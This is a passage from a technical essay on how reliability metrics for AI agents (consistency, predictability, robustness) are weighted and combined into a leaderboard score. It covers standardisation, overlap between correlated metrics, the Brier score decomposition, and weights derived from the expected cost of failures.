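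The correction to the framework's outcome consistency metric shows how spread changes a metric's influence. In the preprint, the metric was $1 - \frac{s^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of a task's results and $\hat p$ is its success rate. For pass/fail results over $K$ runs, $s^2$ is exactly $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so with five runs the formula gave $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$ for every task with mixed results. The code raised this to 0, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. The published formula, $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, gives these tasks 0.36 and 0.04.

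Suppose agent P gets the same result every time on 50% of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on each of the rest. Agent Q gets the same result every time on 60% of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on each of the rest. The preprint's formula gives P 0.50 and Q 0.60, which ranks Q higher. The corrected formula gives P 0.68 and Q 0.62, which ranks P higher.

The correction also changes how much the metric can affect the combined score. Under the old formula, an agent whose runs all agreed on every task scored 1 point higher on the metric than an agent that succeeded in four of five runs on every task. Under the new formula, the difference is 0.64. In a comparison of these two agents, the correction has the same effect as cutting the metric's weight by 36%.

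Princeton University had good reason to replace a formula that didn't work as its designers intended, but the new scale isn't the only sensible one. Without the square, $|2\hat p - 1|$ would also run from 0 for an even split to 1 for identical outcomes, and it would give four successes in five a score of 0.60. Choosing a scale means deciding how bad one failure in five is compared with two, and that decision affects how much outcome consistency influences the overall score.

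### What standardising fixes and what it costs

The usual remedy for unequal spread is to standardise each metric by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every metric a variance of 1. With equal weights on the standardised dimensions, the leaderboard's shares are 34%, 36% and 31%. Equal weighting after standardising produces the same ranking as keeping the original scores and setting the nominal weights to about 43% for consistency, 15% for predictability and 42% for robustness.

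Another common method, min-max rescaling, sets the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1. On this leaderboard it gives almost the same weights as standardising. In general, however, it equalises the ranges but not the variances, as Paruolo and colleagues point out.

The main drawback of standardising is that an agent's score then depends on which other agents are on the list. If the two lowest-ranked agents leave, the standard deviation of predictability drops from 0.130 to 0.087, and the equivalent nominal weight of predictability rises from 15% to 21%. On the two-decimal figures, this is enough to swap two other agents, even though neither has changed. The agent now in twelfth place is ahead of the one in eleventh when all fifteen agents are used to standardise, but behind it when only thirteen are. The margins are small enough that rounding might reverse them.

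Standardising also makes scores from different dates incomparable. If every agent improved by the same amount, the standardised scores wouldn't move, so a leaderboard couldn't show that reliability was rising. Its maintainers could fix this by calculating the means and standard deviations once, from a named group of agents, and reusing them, but the weights would still depend on which agents were in that group. Paruolo and colleagues add that standardising may work badly for very skewed data. Fault robustness is very skewed, with most agents at or near 1 and a few far below.

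Standardising also changes how large a gain in one dimension must be to offset a loss in another. In the original score, a gain of 0.01 in consistency offsets a loss of 0.01 in predictability. In the standardised score, it offsets a loss of 0.03. This rate comes from the spread of the agents' scores, and nobody has argued that consistency matters three times as much to users.

### Six indices, and weights that can't deliver

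Paruolo and colleagues looked for the same problem in six well-known indices. They prefer a different measure of influence, because a variance share can be negative and is then hard to read as a portion of anything. Their "main effect" is the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one could hold a variable fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{var}\big(\operatorname{E}[C \mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{var}(C)}.$$

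If the relationship between the variable and the index is a straight line, $S_i$ is their squared correlation. For curved relationships, the study estimated it with a flexible regression. Main effects are never negative, but with correlated variables they can add up to more than 1. In the dean's case they are 23% for publications and 66% each for teaching and administration, a ratio of almost three to one, where the variance shares have a ratio of 1.7. (In an earlier version of the example, with uncorrelated variables and seven times the variance for publications, the paper gives teaching a main effect of 1/63. It should be 1/9, since main effects add up to 1 when nothing is correlated.)

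To compare influence with stated importance, the study divides each variable's main effect by the main effect of the highest-weighted variable, does the same with the weights, and takes the largest gap between the two ratios. A gap of 0 means every variable's relative influence matches its relative weight.

| Index | Nominal weights | Main effects | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% each | Rescaled to add up to 100%, all between 14% and 19% | 0.36 |
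| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 5% to 40% | Rescaled, the staff-student ratio has 9% for a weight of 20% | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 11% to 33% | All between 78% and 84% | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | A third each | All between 84% and 90% | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | A fifth each | 76% for rule of law, 50% to 63% for the rest | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 1/7 or 2/7 each | 64% and 6% for two parts with the same weight | 0.91 |

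The 2009 Human Development Index is nearly the reverse of the Princeton score. School enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence, because all four variables were strongly correlated and ranked the countries similarly. In such cases, according to the study, the weights are "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 version did well because its three parts had similar variances and covariances. In the Sustainable Society Index, some parts were strongly negatively correlated, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on another.

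The straight-line version of this measure gives main effects of 38% for consistency, 88% for predictability and 27% for robustness in the Princeton dimensions. The largest gap is 0.69, and only the Sustainable Society Index, of the six indices, has a larger one on the same version. However, the sample of fifteen agents is much smaller than those in most of the country and university rankings.

It might seem that a designer could just adjust the weights until the influence came out right. Paruolo and colleagues show that, in the straight-line case, exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 produces any given pattern of relative influence:

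$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and each entry of $\mathbf{g}$ is the metric's standard deviation times its target correlation with the score, up to a common factor. But some of these weights may be negative. The study tried the calculation on all of the six indices except the 2010 Human Development Index, and four of the five needed negative weights to achieve their stated importance. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, did not, but two of its parts that were supposed to matter equally would have needed weights of 16% and 41%.

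Giving correlated metrics equal influence can require a negative weight. Suppose three metrics have the same variance, and the first has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. The first metric gains influence through its correlation with both of the others. For all three to have the same correlation with the score, the weights must be −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. An agent that improved on the first metric alone would then lose points, which would make the score unacceptable, so these metrics can't be given equal influence in practice.

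The Princeton dimensions don't have this problem. The formula gives nominal weights of about 43% for consistency, 11% for predictability and 46% for robustness, all positive.

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose routinely standardising the metrics and multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, so that each metric's correlation with the score is proportional to its intended weight. For standardised metrics, this matches the solution Paruolo and colleagues had found. In a simulated example with five metrics, each of the last two has twice the weight of each of the first three and should therefore share four times as much variance with the score. An ordinary weighted average achieves this ratio when the correlations between metrics are nearly equal but not when they vary widely, while the corrected score achieves it in both cases.

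Beauducel and Kock argue that if a designer has good reasons for the weights, it is hard to justify letting accidents of the data interfere with them. But their method makes the multipliers depend entirely on the data, and they don't discuss what to do if one is negative. Small samples also make the multipliers imprecise. The formula would give predictability a nominal weight of 17% if its true correlation with consistency were at the lower end of the confidence interval, and about 6% if it were at the upper end. The method makes more sense for a stable population with thousands of members than for a list of fifteen agents that changes with every model release.

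### Influence is not importance

A designer can't work out what the weights should be from any of these measures. A variance share describes how much a metric contributes to the differences between a particular set of agents. If every agent verified the customer's identity every time, a metric for identity checks would have a share of zero, and dropping it would leave the ranking unchanged. But a bank would still care about identity checks more than almost anything else. Adding one agent that often skipped them would sharply increase the metric's share, even though identity checks would be no more important than before.

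A metric's large share of influence can be appropriate. Suppose a company works out that a loss of 0.1 in predictability costs it as much as a loss of 0.1 in consistency. Equal nominal weights are then correct for that company, and predictability should dominate the ranking because the agents differ most on it. Standardising the metrics would make the score worse by shrinking differences that cost the company money. Standardising makes more sense when the metrics' units are arbitrary and the designer wants each metric to have a similar effect on the ranking.

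Nobody has shown that 0.1 means the same amount of harm in each dimension of the Princeton score, so the 71% share lacks that justification, and equal shares would lack it too. Paruolo and colleagues first suggest a more modest change, which is to stop presenting the weights as importance and tell users how much influence each variable actually has. A leaderboard could do this with almost no effort.

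## When correlated metrics count the same thing twice

Two reliability metrics can correlate across agents for three reasons. One may contain the other by definition, both may use the same data, or a better underlying model may improve both. A composite score that includes both metrics counts something twice in the first two cases, but may not in the third, because the agent has improved in two ways. The correlation coefficient can be identical in all three, so a designer has to check how the metrics are calculated to tell the cases apart.

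### Overlap by definition

The Brier score contains both calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose an agent states only a few confidence levels. Let $p_k$ be one of them, $w_k$ the share of tasks on which the agent states it, $q_k$ the success rate on those tasks, and $\bar y$ the overall success rate. At a single level, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome is

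$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaging over all levels and splitting up the last term gives

$$\text{Brier} = E - D + U .$$

Here $E = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the calibration error, $D = \sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$ is the resolution, and $U = \bar y(1-\bar y)$ is the uncertainty.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this result to Murphy (1973), and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in full. Resolution is a form of discrimination, since it grows as success rates at different confidence levels diverge. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds.

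The two agents from the first section both succeed on 70% of tasks, so both have an uncertainty of 0.21. Agent A, which always states 70%, has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21. Agent B, which states 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, has a calibration error of 0.029 and a resolution of 0.21, so its Brier score is 0.029. Subtracting each Brier score from 1 gives the 0.79 and 0.97 in the framework.

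Across the fifteen agents on the leaderboard, the Brier-based score has a correlation of 0.99 with calibration and 0.66 with discrimination. (These and the other leaderboard correlations below come from Princeton University's two-decimal figures.) Averaging all three predictability metrics would therefore have counted calibration almost twice. Using the Brier-based score alone prevents this but gives discrimination little influence. For example, the third-ranked agent scores 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, yet has the third-highest Brier-based score, 0.81.

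Discrimination has so little influence because resolution can never exceed uncertainty, which is at most 0.25, while calibration error can be as large as 1. The last-ranked agent has a Brier score of 0.57 and an uncertainty of 0.14, so its calibration error must be at least 0.43, while its resolution can be at most 0.14.

### Overlap through shared data

The two trajectory metrics, one for the order of actions and one for their types, apply different formulas to the same lists of actions, and their correlation is 0.95. They are correlated partly because two runs with the same actions in the same order must also have the same mix of actions, so a perfect score for order guarantees a perfect score for types.

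Princeton University's framework groups these two metrics together, but metrics in different groups can also share data. Trajectory consistency and resource consistency count as separate aspects, each with a third of the consistency score, yet their correlation is 0.74. The resources include the number of actions and API calls, so an agent that takes a long detour on one run in five loses points on both. Outcome consistency has correlations of only −0.14 with trajectory consistency and 0.35 with resource consistency. How steadily the agent works may therefore make up closer to two thirds of the consistency score than the one third assigned to trajectory consistency.

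The three robustness metrics also share data, because each divides by the same baseline accuracy. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 60% under all conditions, but by luck it scores 64% in the baseline runs. Each ratio is then about 0.94, as if the agent were slightly fragile in three ways. On the leaderboard, the correlations between these metrics are 0.30, 0.39 and 0.64, and noise in the shared baseline may account for some of that correlation.

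### A common cause

The reviewer on PREreview worried about a link between consistency and calibration, which have a correlation of 0.41 on the leaderboard. Both metrics depend on whether tasks succeeded, but neither contains the other. Consistency compares repeated runs, while calibration compares outcomes with stated confidence. The most likely reason for the correlation is that some models are better overall than others.

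A correlation like this is no reason to reduce the weights. Suppose a company loses money when its agent treats identical refund requests differently, and separately loses money when staff trust a confident wrong answer. An agent with both faults costs the company more than an agent with one, even if the two faults usually occur together. Reducing the weight on one because they are correlated would understate the loss. The company would double count only if it counted the loss from the same wrong refund under both metrics.

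### When correlation is a good sign

Psychologists who design questionnaires usually want their items to correlate. They distinguish two kinds of measurement. In a reflective model, an underlying trait causes the scores on the items, as a room's temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. In a formative model, the items together make up the thing being measured, as income, education and occupation might make up a person's social status. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) bases the choice between the two models on the direction of causality, whether the items are interchangeable, and whether they should vary together.

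A high correlation between metrics has opposite meanings in reflective and formative scores. The metrics in a reflective score are like thermometers measuring the same temperature. If one disagrees with the rest, it is probably broken, and averaging many that agree reduces the error. In a formative score, a metric that agrees perfectly with another adds nothing, and dropping one that agrees with none of the others would remove part of what the designer meant to measure.

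*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, treats a high Cronbach's alpha as a warning that metrics are redundant. Alpha rises as a set of items becomes more closely correlated, and questionnaire designers commonly want it above 0.7. The index's three metrics have an alpha of −0.70, which would be unacceptable for a questionnaire, but the paper treats it as evidence that the metrics are complementary.

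Alpha is about 0.55 for the three dimensions in the Princeton score, after they are rescaled to equal variance. That is poor if reliability is a single trait, but fine if it is a bundle of different qualities. The second description fits the framework better. Rabanser and colleagues call it a working operationalisation, meaning a practical set of measurements rather than a definition. An agent may behave the same way every time and still fail when a tool breaks, without either measurement being faulty.

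But the two trajectory metrics look more like two measures of the same thing, so one score can contain both kinds of measurement. Beauducel and Kock avoid the word "formative" because it has acquired so many meanings.

### What studies of AI benchmarks have found

Researchers have used factor analysis to explain the correlations among AI test scores by a few unobserved factors. For tests of capability, one general factor usually dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a related method, principal component analysis, on five benchmarks and 19 models, and the first component explained 90%. It cites a figure of 66% from Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models.

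A general factor doesn't make the tests interchangeable, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 language models in 2023: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that the best-fitting statistical models combine a strong general factor with smaller specific factors, which benchmark names only partly explain. Two language models can therefore have the same benchmark totals but different underlying abilities.

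Safety tests are less closely correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and found that they ranked the models differently, with a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. A parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than a factor from random data of the same size would, kept none.

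The Princeton dimensions are much closer to the second pattern. When the three dimensions are rescaled to equal variance, their first principal component explains about 53% of the variance, compared with 33% if they were completely uncorrelated. But fifteen agents are too few to confirm the pattern. The study of 156 models chose its benchmarks partly to have more than 100 models for each, a sample size it described as necessary for a valid factor analysis.

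### How much of predictability is accuracy

The Princeton score overlaps most with accuracy, which isn't one of its metrics. If an agent states 100% confidence after every task, the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome is 0 on each success and 1 on each failure, so its Brier score is the share of tasks it fails. The framework uses one minus the Brier score, which equals the agent's accuracy. The calibration score also equals its accuracy, because all the tasks fall into one bin with a gap of one minus the success rate. Such an agent could go from 50% to 80% on predictability just by solving more tasks, even though its confidence would still give no indication of which tasks it had failed.

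The agents ranked second, third and fourth are close to this, with accuracies of 79.0%, 80.0% and 79.1% and Brier-based scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80. The third-ranked agent also has a calibration score of 0.80 and almost no discrimination, which is nearly how an agent that always claimed to be certain would score. Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent on τ-bench was severely overconfident, and that for most of them, keeping only the most confident answers improved accuracy no more than keeping answers at random.

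Across all fifteen agents, accuracy correlates at 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. It correlates at 0.92 with the overall reliability score, mostly because of predictability, since the mean of consistency and robustness alone correlates with accuracy at only 0.55.

This is awkward for a framework that describes its four dimensions as "independent of raw capability". Rabanser and colleagues do caution that their way of separating reliability from capability is one of several and may not work equally well in every setting. They also answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a good enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a perfectly accurate model, but point out that current models are far from perfect and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways.

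I think that answer holds for reliability as a concept, but the Brier-based score doesn't live up to it.

The overall reliability score reflects something besides accuracy. The agent in thirteenth place has almost twice the accuracy of the agent in tenth (52.8% against 27.6%) but a lower reliability score (0.73 against 0.76). A strong correlation between accuracy and reliability is also compatible with the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy, because on a straight-line fit, ten extra points of accuracy go with only about 2.6 extra points of reliability.

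In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, so they calculated the rank correlation between safety benchmarks and a general capability score. They treat anything below 0.40 as low, and note that capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers please people, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score. On the Princeton leaderboard, the rank correlations with accuracy are 0.90 for predictability, 0.57 for consistency and 0.50 for robustness. Comparing these with the *Safetywashing* figures is a little unfair to the framework, because its accuracy figures come from the same tasks as its reliability metrics, while Ren and colleagues took capability from separate benchmarks.

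One way to reduce the overlap is to compare each agent with a simple rival that always states the agent's own average success rate. The rival's Brier score is the uncertainty term, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, a useful forecast should beat this. Only three of the fifteen agents do, the ones ranked first, fifth and sixth. The usual way to express the comparison is a skill score,

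$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)},$$

which is 0 for the rival and negative for anything worse. The eleventh-ranked agent, with 46.7% accuracy, gets −0.04, while the agents ranked second to fourth get about −0.2 despite accuracies near 80%. Unfortunately, the denominator shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The last-ranked agent gets −3.1, which would overwhelm every other metric in an average. The skill score works better as a separate diagnostic.

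Trying a trivial strategy is a good check on any metric. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.690 on the benchmark's main metric. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Why correlated metrics aren't interchangeable for one agent

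A correlation across agents describes how the agents differ from one another, not what would happen if a developer changed one of them. If the developer of the last-ranked agent, which has an accuracy of 16.7%, made it state 17% confidence after every task, its Brier-based score would rise from 0.43 to 0.86. Its overall reliability would rise from 0.69 to 0.83, enough for seventh place. Its accuracy wouldn't change, despite the correlation of 0.93, and it would be no better at recognising which tasks it had failed.

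The trajectory metrics can also give very different scores to the same agent. An agent that searches, reads and calculates once each in every run, but in a different order every time, gets a perfect score for action types. Changing "search, read, calculate" to "read, calculate, search" takes two edits out of three steps, so the agent gets 0.33 for order on that pair of runs. An auditor who needs a fixed procedure can't use the first score in place of the second, however closely the two correlate across the leaderboard.

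Correlations also depend on which agents are included. Accuracy and predictability have a correlation of 0.93 across all fifteen agents, but only 0.08 among the six highest-ranked. The correlation between the two trajectory metrics barely changes, and is 0.96 among the same six. Six agents is a very small sample, but these results are roughly what one would expect if the first correlation came mostly from the gap between strong and weak models, and the second from how the metrics work.

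Correlations measured on a small group of models can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Five corrections on one example

Suppose a designer measures consistency of action types, consistency of action order, and consistency of outcomes, and wants the agent's path and its outcomes to count equally. Across the field, the two path metrics have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with outcomes, and all three have the same spread. Three agents have these scores:

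| Agent | Action types | Action order | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| K | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| L | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

A plain mean gives the path two thirds of the weight and puts J first. The table compares it with the corrections.

| Method | Weights (types, order, outcomes) | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | **0.800** | 0.750 | 0.760 |
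| Drop action order | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.775 | **0.840** |
| Drop action types | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.750 | **0.775** | 0.690 |
| Average the path metrics first | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.750 | **0.775** | 0.765 |
| First principal component | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | **0.900** | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Inverse-covariance weights | 0.256, 0.256, 0.487 | 0.754 | **0.773** | 0.765 |
| Choquet integral | Depend on the order of the scores | 0.750 | 0.775 | **0.840** |

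Dropping a metric is the simplest correction, and it works well when one metric contains the other. Otherwise, the ranking can depend heavily on which metric the designer drops. L ranks first if the designer drops action order but last if the designer drops action types. Dropping a metric also gives up the benefit of averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing.

Averaging within each group first gives the path exactly half the weight, as the designer wanted, and doesn't require estimating correlations. But it only corrects overlap within the designer's groups. In the Princeton score, it corrects the overlap between the two trajectory metrics but misses the overlap between trajectory and resources. It also treats two metrics in a group the same way whether their correlation is 0.99 or 0.3.

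Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of metrics on which the agents differ most. Here that combination is the two path metrics, and outcomes get no weight. If the designer had measured only action types and outcomes, neither would have dominated. Adding a near copy of one metric removed the other's weight, so the method gives redundant metrics more influence when it should correct for the overlap. It makes more sense for a reflective score, which is meant to measure what the metrics share. Ren and colleagues used it that way to get a single capability score from twelve benchmarks.

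Inverse-covariance weighting does the opposite and gives less weight to metrics that repeat one another. The economist Michael Anderson used it in 2008 to combine the outcomes of early-childhood programmes. For standardised metrics with correlation matrix $R$, the weights are

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'R^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

which are the multipliers that Beauducel and Kock's method gives when the intended weights are equal. In the example each path metric gets $1/1.9$ before rescaling and outcomes get 1, so the result is very close to averaging the path metrics first.

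On real data with few agents, the formula can give unstable weights. For the same three metrics on the leaderboard, it gives −14% to action types, 63% to action order and 51% to outcomes. Removing the second-ranked agent changes the weights to 18%, 33% and 50%. When two metrics are nearly identical, the weights depend on the tiny differences between them, and fifteen agents are too few to estimate those differences reliably. Shrinking the estimated correlations towards zero makes the weights steadier, but more shrinkage also brings them closer to equal.

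The method also discounts correlated metrics whether they measure the same thing or only share a cause, and more data wouldn't fix this. If better models become both more consistent and better calibrated, it discounts both metrics, even where inconsistency and poor calibration each harm the user separately.

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every combination of metrics, not only to each metric. In the example, the designer could give 0.5 to action types alone, 0.5 to action order alone, and 0.5 to the two together, so that the second adds nothing to the first. Outcomes add 0.5 to any combination. The score is then built up from the lowest metric. L scores at least 0.60 on all three metrics, which contributes $0.60 \times 1 = 0.60$. Between 0.60 and 0.78, only its scores for types and outcomes count. Their joint weight is 1, so this range contributes $0.18 \times 1 = 0.18$. Between 0.78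 and 0.90, only its score for types counts, which contributes $0.12 \times 0.5 = 0.06$. The total is 0.84.

With these weights, the integral uses only the better of the two path scores, which is why L does so well despite its erratic order. Giving 0.25 to each path metric alone and 0.5 to the pair would reproduce the group average, and values in between express partial redundancy. The method can represent overlap more precisely than the others, but someone has to set the weights. Three metrics have six free weights, and the eight metrics in the Princeton score would have 254. Data from fifteen agents isn't enough to estimate that many, and few experts could set them consistently.

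For a leaderboard of this size, averaging within groups is the safest of the five, provided that the designer bases the groups on the metrics' formulas and underlying data rather than on estimated correlations. In the Princeton score, that would mean moving resource consistency closer to the trajectory metrics, or at least removing the step counts from it. Another option is to leave the metrics uncombined. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same measurements as the Princeton group but keeps them separate and sets a minimum result for each. Even then, readers should treat good results on both calibration and the Brier-based score as roughly one piece of evidence.

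## Deriving weights from the consequences of failure

An organisation that can estimate what its agent's failures cost can calculate weights instead of guessing them. It can work out how much a small improvement in each metric would save, and weight the metrics in proportion to those savings. The PREreview reviewer who asked for weights based on reversibility, oversight and stakes named the right inputs, and a short formula can combine them.

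### A model of expected loss

Suppose an agent fails on a share $f$ of its tasks. Somebody catches a share $d$ of these failures before they take effect, and redoing the work costs $k$ each time. Of the failures that nobody catches, a share $r$ is reversible at a cost of $u$ each, and the rest are irreversible and cost $c$ each. The expected loss per task is

$$L = f\big[(1-d)\,m + dk\big], \qquad m = ru + (1-r)c ,$$

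where $m$ is the average cost of an uncaught failure.

As an invented example, let $f = 0.1$, $r = 0.95$, $u = 10$, $c = 2{,}000$ and $k = 2$, in any currency. An uncaught failure then costs $9.5 + 100 = 109.5$ on average.

| Deployment | Failures caught | Reversible share | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0% | 95% | 10.95 |
| Oversight | 90% | 95% | 1.275 |
| No oversight, everything reversible | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
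| Oversight, everything reversible | 90% | 100% | 0.28 |

The 5% of failures that nobody can undo cause more than 90% of the loss in the first row, so making every failure reversible helps slightly more than catching 90% of failures. Designers can build in some of this reversibility. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists code snapshots and cancellation windows for transactions among the ways to plan for recovery before an agent starts work.

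The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing successes. A reviewer can't tell in advance which tasks have failed, so catching failures means checking good work too. If reviewers check a share $q$ of all tasks at a cost of $v$ each, the loss per task rises by $qv$. In the example, reviewing everything saves 9.675 per task before this cost, so it is worthwhile only if each review costs less than that. If every failure is reversible, the saving is only 0.72, and a review that costs 1 costs more than it saves. Reviewers also reject some good work, but this matters less here. Rejecting 5% of the successes would add 0.09 to the loss per task.

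### A metric's weight is the loss it avoids

The weight of a metric $x_i$ is the loss avoided per unit of improvement, $W_i = -\partial L/\partial x_i$. Dividing each $W_i$ by their sum gives nominal weights that add up to 1. Most metrics affect the loss through the failure rate or the share of failures caught, so two derivatives do most of the work:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = (1-d)m + dk, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = f(m-k).$$

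Without oversight, cutting the failure rate by one percentage point saves 1.095 per task. When oversight catches 90% of failures, the same reduction saves 0.1275. Oversight therefore lowers the weight of any metric whose benefit comes from preventing failures.

**Robustness** is one of those things. Let $\pi$ be the share of tasks on which conditions are disturbed, $A_0$ the accuracy under normal conditions and $R$ the robustness score, so that accuracy under disturbance is $R A_0$. The overall failure rate is

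$$f = 1 - A_0\big[1 - \pi(1-R)\big],$$

and the weight of robustness is $\pi A_0\,[(1-d)m + dk]$. It is proportional to how often disturbances happen.

This is a reason to set separate weights for the three robustness metrics, which the Princeton score weights equally. Customers word their requests differently every day, while a database may change its date format twice a year. The tests can also be much harsher than the deployment. The Princeton group made 20% of tool calls fail, so an agent that makes ten calls per task would meet at least one fault on 89% of tasks. If only 1% of calls fail in practice, it would meet one on about 10% of tasks. A company with dependable tools should give fault robustness a correspondingly small weight.

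**Discrimination** has value only if somebody acts on the agent's confidence. Suppose reviewers check the share $q$ of tasks on which the agent is least confident. These tasks include a share $h$ of all the failures, and the reviewers recognise a share $e$ of the failures they see. Then $d = he$, and

$$L = f\big[(1-he)\,m + hek\big] + qv .$$

If the agent's confidence carries no information, $h$ equals $q$. Suppose reviewers check 30% of tasks and recognise 90% of the failures among them, and each review costs 10. With uninformative confidence, the loss is 11.05, slightly worse than with no review. If the least confident 30% of tasks include 70% of the failures, reviewing those tasks reduces the loss to 7.18. Reviewing every task would give a loss of 11.275, so of these options, only partial review guided by informative confidence is better than no review.

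Finding 70% of the failures this way requires a discrimination score of about 0.8, if confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for successes and failures. Between 0.5 and 0.8, each gain of 0.01 avoids a loss of 0.13 on average. The same gain avoids no loss if there is no review, or if reviewers check every task and so see all the failures anyway. This partial review therefore raises the weight of discrimination from zero and lowers the weight of robustness by 62%.

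Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind between real models in *READY or Not*. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, in which the agent answers a clinical question and states its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. A hospital would need almost a quarter fewer reviews if it chose Sonnet 5, despite its slightly lower accuracy. The figures depend on the study's assumptions about the human reviewers, and a target of 76% is modest for medical work.

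An unattended agent can also use its confidence to decide whether to decline a task. If handing the task to a person who will do it correctly carries a loss of 10, and a failure carries an average loss of 109.5, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of failure is above about 9% (10/109.5). If every failure can be reversed at a loss of 10, handing over never reduces the expected loss. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and escalates to a person. Under the loss model, escalating is better only when it has a smaller expected loss than attempting the task.

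A fixed cut-off like 9% needs calibration as well as discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that blocks a code change whenever its agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. The agent's 90%-confidence warnings are right only 55% of the time, so the team blocks dozens of good changes. With enough past outcomes, the team could correct the percentages itself, but not if the agent gave real and imaginary bugs the same confidence. Calibration is therefore worth most to users who have no record of outcomes yet.

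**Outcome consistency** does not affect the average loss if accuracy stays fixed, though it can matter in ways the basic formula leaves out. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and an agent that fails one attempt in ten at every task both lose an average of 10.95 per task.

Testing is one of them, since only the first agent has fixed weak spots that a company can find and avoid.

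Unequal treatment is another consequence. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$, two identical requests get different results with probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over tasks, this is exactly $(1 - C_{\text{out}})/2$, where $C_{\text{out}}$ is the outcome consistency score computed from true success rates. Scores estimated from five runs are somewhat too high. If someone such as an auditor or customer compares a share $z$ of requests with an identical one, and each mismatch costs $g$, the weight of outcome consistency is $zg/2$.

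Retries have the opposite effect. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is the average success rate plus $(1 - C_{\text{out}})/4$. If failed attempts do no damage and the user can recognise a success, the weight of outcome consistency is $-V/4$, where $V$ is the value of a success. Outcome consistency can therefore deserve a positive, zero or negative weight.

The other consistency metrics also matter indirectly. **Trajectory consistency** can make reviews quicker because a familiar sequence of actions is easier to check. **Resource consistency** doesn't change the average bill, but it matters if large swings in usage cause problems of their own. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request, and the larger run could exceed a rate limit.

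The framework's safety score comes closest to the loss model, since it multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity. But its severity scale penalizes a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low-severity one, while in the example here an irreversible failure costs 200 times as much as a reversible one. A company would have to replace the scale with its own costs before deriving a weight from the score.

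### Three deployments

Another example with invented numbers shows the effect of context. In all three deployments below, the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks under normal conditions, half of requests have unusual wording, and a tool fault occurs in 5% of tasks.

- A coding assistant works with the partial review described above. Version control makes 99% of its failures reversible, so an uncaught failure costs 29.9 on average.
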